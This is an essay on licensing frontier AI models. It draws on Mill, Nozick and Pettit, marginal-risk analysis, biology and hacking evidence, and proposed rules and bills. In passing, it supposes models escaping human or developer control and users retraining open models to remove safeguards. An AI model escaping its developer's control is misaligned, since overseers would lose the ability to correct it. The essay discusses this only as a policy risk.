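Chip registers, inspections and refused applications all restrict people's freedom to some degree, and whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the models are. American courts already have a strict test for how certain a danger must be before they ban a publication. The test comes from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, but it doesn't explain why the danger must be so certain. Philosophers have long argued about when a government may stop someone from doing something that will probably be harmless. The answers of John Stuart Mill, Robert Nozick and Philip Pettit would lead to quite different conclusions about AI licensing.

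### Mill and the sale of poisons

In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers how a government should treat the sale of poisons. A rule that obstructs murderers also obstructs people who buy poison for good reasons, and Mill would have allowed a ban only if poison had no use except murder. He accepts that governments may act to prevent crime, but he thinks this power is much easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because an official can fairly describe almost anything people do as making some crime easier.

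Mill rejects requiring every buyer of poison to have a doctor's certificate, since this would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get poison for honest purposes. He prefers a warning label and a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was sold, and its intended use. A buyer with no prescription might also have to bring a witness. A determined murderer could still buy arsenic under these rules, but would find it much harder to use it without getting caught.

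Larkspur could keep a similar register for a closed model by checking customers' identities and storing their requests. On Mill's reasoning, a government might require such records, but making every customer get approval first would be like requiring the doctor's certificate, which he opposed. People ask chatbots about their marriages and their politics, so a register of their questions is far more intrusive than a register of arsenic sales, and Mill might well have objected to it too.

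The register fails for an open-weight model because anyone can copy a downloaded model without Larkspur knowing, whereas arsenic gets used up. A register also relies on fear of arrest, which may deter most poisoners but not a hostile government or an attacker who expects to die. Mill was thinking of a product that kills a few people at a time, and he might have accepted the certificate if one purchase could kill thousands.

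Mill did accept some licenses. In the same chapter he says that only people "of known or vouched-for respectability of conduct" should run beer houses, and that the state should withdraw the license if a house becomes a place for planning crimes. But he opposed limiting the number of beer houses to make drink harder to get, which he thought treated workers like children. An AI license open to any careful developer would resemble the license he accepted, while a whitelist with room for only a few companies would resemble the limit he opposed.

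### Nozick and the epileptic driver

The libertarian Robert Nozick believed that individuals have strong rights against both their neighbors and the state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he admits that risk is a serious problem for this view. Almost everything people do has some chance of hurting someone, so a government that forbade every risk would leave nobody free. Nozick considers a cutoff for the acceptable chance of harming others, set lower for worse harms. But he finds no principled place to put it, because his tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights.

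Nozick makes more progress on who should pay. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Forbidding that person to drive makes others safer, but it is a heavy burden in a society that depends on cars. Nozick thinks the ban can be legitimate if the people it protects compensate the person for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He would not compensate a manufacturer forbidden to use an efficient but dangerous process, since the manufacturer can earn a living in other ways.

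If an agency refused Larkspur a license, Larkspur would be in the manufacturer's position. It could still sell its older models, and the public would owe it nothing for the lost profit. An independent security researcher who could not get onto an access list might be more like the epileptic driver, at least after frontier models become a normal part of the job. The researcher may be harmless, and bears the burden because examiners can't tell who is harmless. The public might owe that researcher a subsidy, or paid time at an approved firm.

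Nozick concludes from this that if a ban hurts the people it restrains more than it helps everyone else, the public won't be willing to pay the compensation, so the ban won't happen. He thinks that is the right result. Suppose, for example, that a whitelist costs 50,000 researchers $4,000 a year each. If the government would not spend $200 million a year to compensate them, it probably doesn't think the danger is very great.

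Nozick is stricter about what he calls preventive restraint, restrictions such as curfews and gun control that lower the risk of people violating others' rights. He thinks such restraint is illegitimate if the harm depends on a decision to do wrong that the person has not yet made. Most people who want Larkspur's model have made no such decision, so his view counts against a whitelist of users. It counts less against a rule for models that might escape human control, because harm from an escape would not require anyone to decide to do wrong.

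It is harder to say whether restricting open weights counts as preventive restraint. Nozick does not count "laws forbidding the publication of the plans of bank alarm systems" as preventive restraint, but gives no reason. Weights that let anyone break into a bank's computers look a lot like those plans. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's wider theory fails at every step. But the point about the epileptic driver doesn't depend on the rest of the theory, since it seems unfair for a few people to bear the whole burden of everyone's safety.

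### Pettit's doorkeeper

Philip Pettit's objection to arbitrary power applies to a licensing agency as well as to private access lists. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. Suppose an agency approved every application but could refuse any without giving a reason. Larkspur would still lose some freedom, because it would have to stay on good terms with the agency and might avoid releasing a model that criticized the government.

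Pettit does not oppose every license, because he thinks a law need not dominate anyone if the people subject to it share control over the officials who make and apply it. Under his "tough-luck test," someone who loses should have reason to see the decision as bad luck and not as the work of officials who are hostile or indifferent to them. If Larkspur failed a published test that its larger competitor also had to take, and could challenge the result in court, it could reasonably see this as tough luck. Anthropic could not see the June 12 letter that way, because Lutnick gave no reasons and no other developer received such a letter.

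The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that officials can have discretion without having arbitrary power, as the Federal Reserve does when it pursues goals that Congress has set. Some philosophers think power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, control the officials. Others think the people affected must control the officials, directly or indirectly. A clear American whitelist might satisfy the first group, but the second would object that a university in Nairobi has no say over Congress.

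Pettit wants the law to protect people from private power as well as from the state, so his view also gives a reason for regulating AI. If Larkspur is free to release anything it likes, everyone else's safety depends on Larkspur's judgment, and the public may have no more control over Larkspur than over an unaccountable official.

Pettit's tests mainly concern who controls a decision and give little guidance on how much danger would justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community where fair and public rules govern the smallest details of life. Nobody there is under arbitrary power, yet people can hardly choose anything for themselves. A licensing agency could be equally fair and still ban harmless models, so it also makes sense to consider how much a law interferes with people. *Freedom and Actual Interference*, a reply to Pettit, points out that a law can interfere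 with people a little and protect them from much greater interference. Many supporters of AI licensing reason this way when they compare a delayed release with a deadly attack, but the comparison supports licensing only if the license would prevent the attack.

### What one more model adds

Whether blocking a model would prevent an attack depends on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what attackers could do with other tools. A model that repeats facts from a public library adds very little danger. By early 2025 experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right way to judge open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

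*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out steps for assessing how much risk a model adds. An analyst should first say who might misuse the model and how, then describe the risk and the defenses that exist without it. Only then should the analyst look for evidence of extra risk, ask how easily new defenses could deal with it, and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps.

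They then applied the method and found clear evidence that open models had made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people. They rated the extra risk from automatically finding software flaws as low, because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for it. That rating is now out of date, since Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws two years later.

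Before releasing a model, developers can compare it with what is already available. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which people could already download, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. It also warns that a comparison on release day can miss later harm, because users may retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

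An example with invented figures shows how much the comparison can matter. Suppose Larkspur wants to publish the weights of a new model, and an agency is considering forbidding this for five years. Each year that a model this strong is free to download adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Over five years that adds five percentage points, and 5 percent of 10,000 is 500 expected deaths.

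If a foreign company publishes an equally capable model six months later, attackers can use that one instead, so blocking Larkspur removes only six months of extra risk.

| Invented case | Extra risk avoided by blocking Larkspur | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent open model for five years | 5 years × 1 point = 5 points | 500 |
| Equivalent arrives after six months | 0.5 years × 1 point = 0.5 points | 50 |
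| Equivalent arrives after six months, and the first six months are the most dangerous | 0.5 years × 3 points = 1.5 points | 150 |
| Equivalent is already available | None | 0 |

In the third case, the extra risk starts at three points a year because hospitals and software companies aren't ready for the model. A six-month delay is then worth three times as much, but only if they use the time to prepare.

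Blocking the model also does harm, which shrinks along with the benefit. If Larkspur's model would help researchers save 40 lives a year, blocking it costs 200 lives in the first case and 20 in the second. The benefit is 2.5 times the harm in both cases, so the arrival of an equivalent model does not automatically make blocking a mistake. But a licensing system needs the same inspectors and lawyers, and gives officials the same power over developers, however short the delay is. It therefore gets harder to justify as open models catch up.

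*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. An American licensing requirement for developers would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 in China.

Judging each model only by what it adds can also mislead a regulator. Suppose ten companies, one after another, release models that each raise the yearly risk by a tenth of a point. Each company can say that its own model makes almost no difference, but together they have added a full point. Nozick noticed the same problem with risky acts in general. He thought banning them all would be too strict, and that choosing which to allow would take some central authority. A regulator could avoid being misled by also comparing each new model with the tools available in a fixed earlier year.

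### The evidence on biology

Advocates of licensing mention biological weapons more often than any other danger, and the best experiment so far gives them only limited support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had the internet but no AI.

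Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

These results are less reassuring than they look. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

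The trial also did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for a real attacker. But a trained biologist is better than a beginner at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, so AI might help an expert attacker more. The biggest limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

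Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

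A company that treats its model as having reached a threshold has not proved that anyone could make a weapon with it. Still, if open models remain six to twelve months behind, one as capable as Opus 5.5 could be free to download by September 2027, and users could remove its safeguards. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and more participants would provide the strongest evidence about such a model. Until someone does, nobody can say with much confidence how much more AI can help than it did in 2025, when its help was modest.

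### The evidence on hacking

The evidence of actual harm is better for AI-assisted hacking. On November 3, 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

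The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. AI still added to the risk because it made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A tool that lets a criminal attack many more targets is dangerous even if it exploits only known weaknesses.

An American license probably would not have prevented much of this. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to hacking software designed for authorized testing, which criminals combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers," who sell unauthorized access to companies' models. A cheap open model may be too small for a license to cover, or may come from abroad. A license to release a closed model would not stop resellers unless it also required the developer to control its customers' accounts.

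On December 1 the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had not planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This result is a better argument for testing the next models before release than the fall attacks, in which criminals used cheap models, because it shows what the strongest models can do.

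AI also helps defenders. Martin reported that the developers of Linux fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Victims of hacking can often restore their systems and recover some of their losses, though an attack that shuts down a hospital can do permanent harm.

### When there is no remedy afterward

The choice is difficult because people have seen more harm from hacking but have more reason to fear biological attacks. If a release contributed to an epidemic, the usual alternatives to advance permission would all fail. Nobody can recall an open model, and police might never find the attacker. Nobody could compensate the dead, as Nozick recognized, and Larkspur could not afford to compensate their families. Paying $1 million for each of 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion, which is more than 160 years of its revenue. Since Larkspur can't lose more than it owns, the threat of lawsuits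 gives it too little reason to guard against a disaster that large.

Opponents can reply with Mill's warning about prevention. If a tiny chance of enormous harm is enough to require permission, officials can justify almost any restriction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh the benefits of most products, and no test could prove that the chance was smaller. An official could use the same arithmetic to justify requiring a license to study biology. Opponents could also use it against AI licensing, since there may be a one-in-a-million chance that blocking a model would delay a vaccine that could have stopped a pandemic, or that a licensing agency would help a dictator take permanent control. These probabilities are guesses, so a government can't learn much by multiplying them by the size of the harm.

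Both arguments are sound, and the way to respect both is to ask officials for evidence. Nozick's sliding cutoff seems roughly right, though no principle fixes the exact line. Legislatures draw similar lines when they set speed limits. When a harm would be huge and permanent, it is reasonable to require less certainty than Justice Stewart, who wanted to know that the damage would "surely" follow. But an official should still have to show that, in tests, the model gave people substantially more dangerous help than anything they could already download.

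By that standard, the case for requiring permission is strongest before a company publishes the weights of a model that may help people make biological weapons. It is weaker for closed models, which the company can switch off, and for hacking tools that criminals can already get elsewhere. If tests of Larkspur's model showed no increase in people's ability to make biological weapons, the agency would have to let the company publish the weights, and decisions like this would sometimes turn out to be wrong.

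## Can a licensing system be designed to meet these objections?

A rule requiring officials to show real danger does little for developers if officials can ignore it or take a year to apply it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Ben Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

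This seems sensible, because Congress would probably have to write the law years before the Supreme Court settled whether weights are speech. If Congress left out the protections and courts later decided that weights are speech, a judge could strike down the whole system, perhaps while the agency was holding back a dangerous model. If Congress included them and weights turned out not to be speech, the agency would have spent some extra time and money on hearings. The protections would still have done some good, since a company that depends on an official's goodwill is in a weak position whatever it sells. But each protection also limits what the agency can do about a model that really is dangerous.

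### Seven rules for a licensing agency

Congress could turn this principle into seven rules, several of which adapt the safeguards that courts already require of film censors and parade officials.

First, the agency would publish the tests a model must take and the score that counts as a failure. This answers Dean Ball's complaint, made in June for the Foundation for American Innovation, that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would not license models, shows how precise such criteria can be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do this in one of a few listed ways, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying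 out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

These limits leave officials little room to object to a model's politics. But the bill's test of a developer's precautions is whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. An official applying it could decide that a chatbot with unwelcome opinions has few benefits. A licensing law should copy the bill's definition of catastrophic risk but leave out the weighing of benefits.

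Some of the test questions would have to stay secret, because publishing them could help people who want to build weapons and let developers train their models to pass the test. A judge or an outside panel could read the secret questions every year and check that none concerned politics.

The second rule requires the agency to issue a license to anyone who meets the criteria. An official could not, for example, refuse Anthropic a license because of a "lack of trust." Gun laws show why this matters. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that let officials refuse a permit to carry a handgun if they thought the applicant lacked "proper cause." The Court did not question the laws of 43 other states, where officials generally had to give a permit to anyone who met fixed conditions, but it warned that long waits or very high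 fees could make even those laws unconstitutional.

Third, the company could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline, so an official could no longer block a product by ignoring the application. American drug law once worked this way. Under the 1938 law that followed the strep-medicine disaster, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence that it was safe. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to make companies wait for approval.

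Thalidomide shows the danger of approving applications automatically when a deadline passes, since a less stubborn reviewer than Frances Kelsey might have let the 60 days run out. It also shows that an official can get around a deadline by asking for more paperwork. An AI law could prevent this by letting the agency call an application incomplete only once, but a reviewer with doubts like Kelsey's would then have less time.

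A fourth rule would require written reasons for every refusal. Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave none. The agency could put dangerous technical details in a sealed appendix for the company's lawyers and a few experts with security clearances, and publish the rest.

Fifth, a refusal would go quickly to an independent judge, and the agency would have to prove its case. Letting customers challenge a refusal would also help, since they have less to fear from the agency than a developer does. The company that sued in June, Legion LegalTech, was a customer.

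The sixth rule would exempt small developers and most research. This answers part of the objection about equal opportunity and limits surveillance, since officials would need to watch only the few places that can train a covered model. The FRONTIER Act is designed to keep its exemptions from shrinking as computing gets cheaper. The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This protects a university laboratory from being covered by accident, but if small models became dangerous, the department could do nothing about them until Congress passed another law.

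Finally, the law would expire after, say, five years unless Congress voted to renew it. England's press licensing ended in 1695 because the Act had an expiry date and the Commons refused to extend it. If the Act had been permanent, its opponents would have needed enough votes in both houses to repeal it. An expiry date is especially useful for AI because licensing gets harder to justify as open models catch up. But it doesn't guarantee a serious review, since legislators often renew laws with little debate.

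Even a license with all seven rules would leave officials a way around it. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit AI companies, while the government's power to sanction those companies has few clear limits. The agency might approve Larkspur's model on Monday, and the Commerce Department might send an export-control letter about it on Tuesday. To prevent this, the law would have to bar officials from using other powers to take back what a license allows. A president would probably resist giving up a tool that works within hours. Congress could let officials keep it for real emergencies if they had to justify each use to a judge within a few days.

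### One application, from filing to appeal

Suppose Congress has enacted these rules for the publication of weights only. Larkspur wants to publish the weights of the model it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agency has 45 days to decide, slightly less than the time the Supreme Court rejected as too long for Chicago's film censors. It may refuse if, after examiners have tried to remove the model's safeguards, the model scores more than 15 percentage points higher on a biological-weapons test than the best model people can already download. The details and scores in this example are invented.

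Larkspur applies on March 1, with its own test results and a copy of the weights for the agency's secure computers. On March 5 the agency uses its one chance to call the application incomplete, because a security report is missing. Larkspur sends the report on March 8, and the 45 days begin.

On April 17 the agency refuses. Larkspur's model answered 62 percent of 200 questions correctly, while the best open model answered 46 percent. The gap is 16 points, one more than the law allows. The agency publishes the scores and its reasons, puts the questions and answers in a sealed appendix, and asks a federal judge to confirm the refusal. If the agency had done nothing by April 22, Larkspur could have published.

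In court, Larkspur argues that 200 questions are too few to measure a gap this precisely. Its statistician treats the two sets of answers as independent samples and calculates a margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.096

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points. If the judge has no other evidence about the gap, there is a roughly 58 percent chance that it is above 15 points.

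The result depends on how sure the judge has to be. If the agency only has to show that the gap is more likely than not above the limit, it wins narrowly. If Congress has chosen the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence," the agency loses and Larkspur can publish. The standard of proof may therefore matter more than the pass mark, although lawmakers would probably argue more about the pass mark. Lengthening the test to 2,000 questions would also help by cutting the margin of error to about 3 points.

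If Congress chose the lower standard, the judge upholds the refusal on May 20, 80 days after Larkspur applied. Larkspur appeals, and the appeals court has 30 days to rule. In the meantime, Larkspur sells access to the model from its own servers, which it can do because the license covers only the weights.

On June 10 a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that scores 55 percent. The gap is now 7 points, so Larkspur drops its appeal and applies again, and the agency has to approve the application. The refusal has delayed publication by a few months. That delay was worthwhile only if hospitals and vaccine makers used the time to prepare.

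### Rules for companies instead of models

Congress might avoid some of these difficulties by regulating AI without a license. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law that would apply to large companies instead of particular models. It might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. American law often regulates financial companies and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. Such a law would cover OpenAI, where Ball now works.

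Ball and Ramakrishnan think the number of training operations is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that worked through a problem before answering and beat many larger models at coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better on many tasks when they run longer before answering, and a count of training operations doesn't measure this improvement.

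The count is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes the original run and later fine-tuning but doesn't mention artificial data. Suppose Larkspur builds a smaller model with 0.85 × 10²⁶ operations in the main run, 0.1 × 10²⁶ in later training, and 0.1 × 10²⁶ to generate data. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold; otherwise it is 0.95 × 10²⁶. Larkspur would have a strong reason to arrange its work to stay below the threshold, and officials would have a reason to inspect its records closely.

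A company's spending is easier to check, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier. So their plan would spare nearly everyone else and require little surveillance. But it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

The plan does less to answer the objections about speech and arbitrary power, because it mainly determines which companies a law covers, and Congress could impose mild or strict duties on those companies. A duty to publish a safety plan would threaten few people's rights. A license to operate as an AI company would be worse than a license for a single model, because an official who withdrew it could stop everything the company made, much as the radio commission shut down Robert Shuler's whole station.

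### The Great American AI Act and licensed auditors

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls the Great American AI Act the most serious bipartisan effort so far at a broad AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on June 4, 2026. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers would not need government approval before releasing a model. They would have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The government would license private auditors to check whether each company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator."

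Parts of the proposal have since advanced separately. On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write into law the Commerce Department's AI standards center, which would license the auditors under the June draft (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). St. George wrote that same week that Congress did not expect a vote on AI regulation soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026).

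The July bill is much easier on medium-sized companies than the June draft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and each would have needed a licensed auditor. Larkspur earns $600 million, so it would have needed one. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one. Bellwether would probably meet both thresholds, but Larkspur would not.

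If Larkspur had spent $1 billion on AI in those three years, it would still have to publish a safety plan, pay an ordinary independent auditor to check each year that it followed the plan, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation. Larkspur would also have to file a statement naming its owners, offices and contacts before it could develop or operate a frontier model. It would only have to file the statement and pay a fee, so this requirement is not really a license, though it sounds like one.

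Licensed auditors would reduce officials' direct control over developers, but officials could regain some control through the auditors. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the auditor had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Being too strict isn't a listed ground for revocation, so an auditor has a reason to demand needless precautions, like Milton's cautious licenser. An official who wanted to hurt Bellwether could also quietly pressure its auditor, and outsiders might not notice. But an auditor also wants to keep its client, which gives it a reason to be less strict.

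An AI safety group thought the draft did not do enough about "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so people who wanted stronger rules could not simply turn to their state legislature.

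### Disclosure, liability and rules about uses

Congress could also drop the licensed auditors and rely on disclosure. Even this seemingly mildest option raises a free-speech problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. Larkspur would probably have a weak objection to telling officials that a thief had copied its weights, but a stronger one to publishing an essay on its model's effect on society.

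Incident reports also depend on a clear duty to report. OpenAI told European regulators about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important gaps in the EU's reporting duty. It argues that regulators must interpret the duty according to its purpose, or similar incidents could go unreported.

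Liability would let companies release models freely but make them pay for harm they carelessly cause. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have combined liability with required safety plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the duty it placed on developers to take reasonable care to avoid disasters, which the bill defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness caused one. No official could have stopped a release by refusing permission, but a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

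Congress could deal with that by requiring developers to carry insurance, as it does for nuclear power plants. But if no insurer would cover Larkspur's model, Larkspur couldn't release it. Private insurers would then have a licensing agency's power to block a release, with no deadline for deciding and no duty to explain a refusal.

Opponents of licensing often prefer to regulate what people do with AI. Stout points out that the government's complaints about Kimi K3 concerned fraudulent access to another company's model and smuggled chips, and thinks policy should target such conduct rather than open weights. Punishing someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers leaves everyone else free to use that model.

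But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules about uses can be at least as burdensome as rules about models, and cite the EU AI Act and several American state bills. If every clinic and employer had to document how it used AI, some would stop buying it, and Larkspur would lose customers even though no rule applied to it. Regulators looking for forbidden uses might also want to read what people ask their chatbots, which is more intrusive than inspecting a data center.

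The table compares these options with a discretionary license, which officials can refuse for any reason they like.

| Option | Does it restrain speech in advance? | Does it give officials arbitrary power? | Does it deny newcomers an equal chance? | Does it need intrusive surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary license | Yes, for as long as officials like | Yes | Yes, if officials favor established companies | Some, to find unlicensed models |
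| License with the seven rules | Yes, but briefly and on narrow grounds | Much less | Mostly above the threshold, though users lose open models | Some, at large data centers |
| Rules for large companies | Only if Congress adds a license | Depends on the duties | Little, until a company grows | Little, since spending identifies them |
| Licensed auditors | No | Some, through pressure on auditors | Little under the July bill | Auditors see inside the largest companies |
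| Disclosure and incident reports | No, but they compel speech | Little, if the duties are clear | Little, if small companies are exempt | Little |
| Liability | No, though fear of lawsuits may stop lawful releases | Little, since courts decide | Some, if only large companies can get insurance | Little |
| Rules about uses | Depends on the use | Depends on how broad the rules are | Some, through costs for small businesses | Possibly a lot, if officials check conversations |

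The alternatives meet most of the four objections better than a discretionary license does, and often better than a license with the seven rules. The main reason to prefer a license is that no alternative reliably keeps dangerous weights off the internet unless Congress adds a power to block releases.

### What better design cannot fix

Some critics would oppose even the best-designed license. When Sam Altman proposed licensing in 2023, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* rejected any requirement for a license to build AI products. It argued that licensing would slow innovation, raise costs for competitors and help China. A high threshold and a short deadline would reduce those effects. But Larkspur still could not publish for 47 days after it first applied, and the agency did not have to prove anything during that time. People who think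 nobody should need the state's permission to publish will object to that wait however fair the tests are.

Other critics object only to how the government has used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the 2026 American system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after a model's release, but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The seven rules could persuade these critics.

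Some safety advocates might stop supporting a licensing system that releases a model by default when the agency misses its deadline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) warns that people who experiment with a published model may unlock abilities its developer never found. A model could therefore become more dangerous after passing its tests, when nobody can recall it. An agency with too few examiners could let such a model out by missing the deadline.

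Automatic approval when the agency misses its deadline may be tolerable for a closed model, because the agency could still order the company to switch it off. For open weights, Congress could instead send overdue applications to a judge, and the agency would have perhaps ten days to justify any further delay. Larkspur would lose the certainty of a fixed release date, and safety advocates would still worry that the judge might allow the release.

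Deadlines also limit which tests an agency can run. The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work took 39 sessions for each participant. At five sessions a week, that is almost eight weeks, longer than Larkspur's 45 days even without the time needed to recruit participants and analyze the results. An agency held to that deadline would have to rely on written questions, which can test whether a model can describe a technique correctly but not whether a beginner could follow its advice. Congress could allow six months for a better experiment, but a court that treated weights as speech would be unlikely to accept a wait that long.

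Larkspur could give examiners an early version of the model while it was still training, so that the experiment could start months before the application. But an early version might lack abilities that appear later in training, so the examiners would have to repeat some of their work on the finished model. Officials would also learn about each new model before Larkspur had announced it, which a company that already distrusts the agency may not want.
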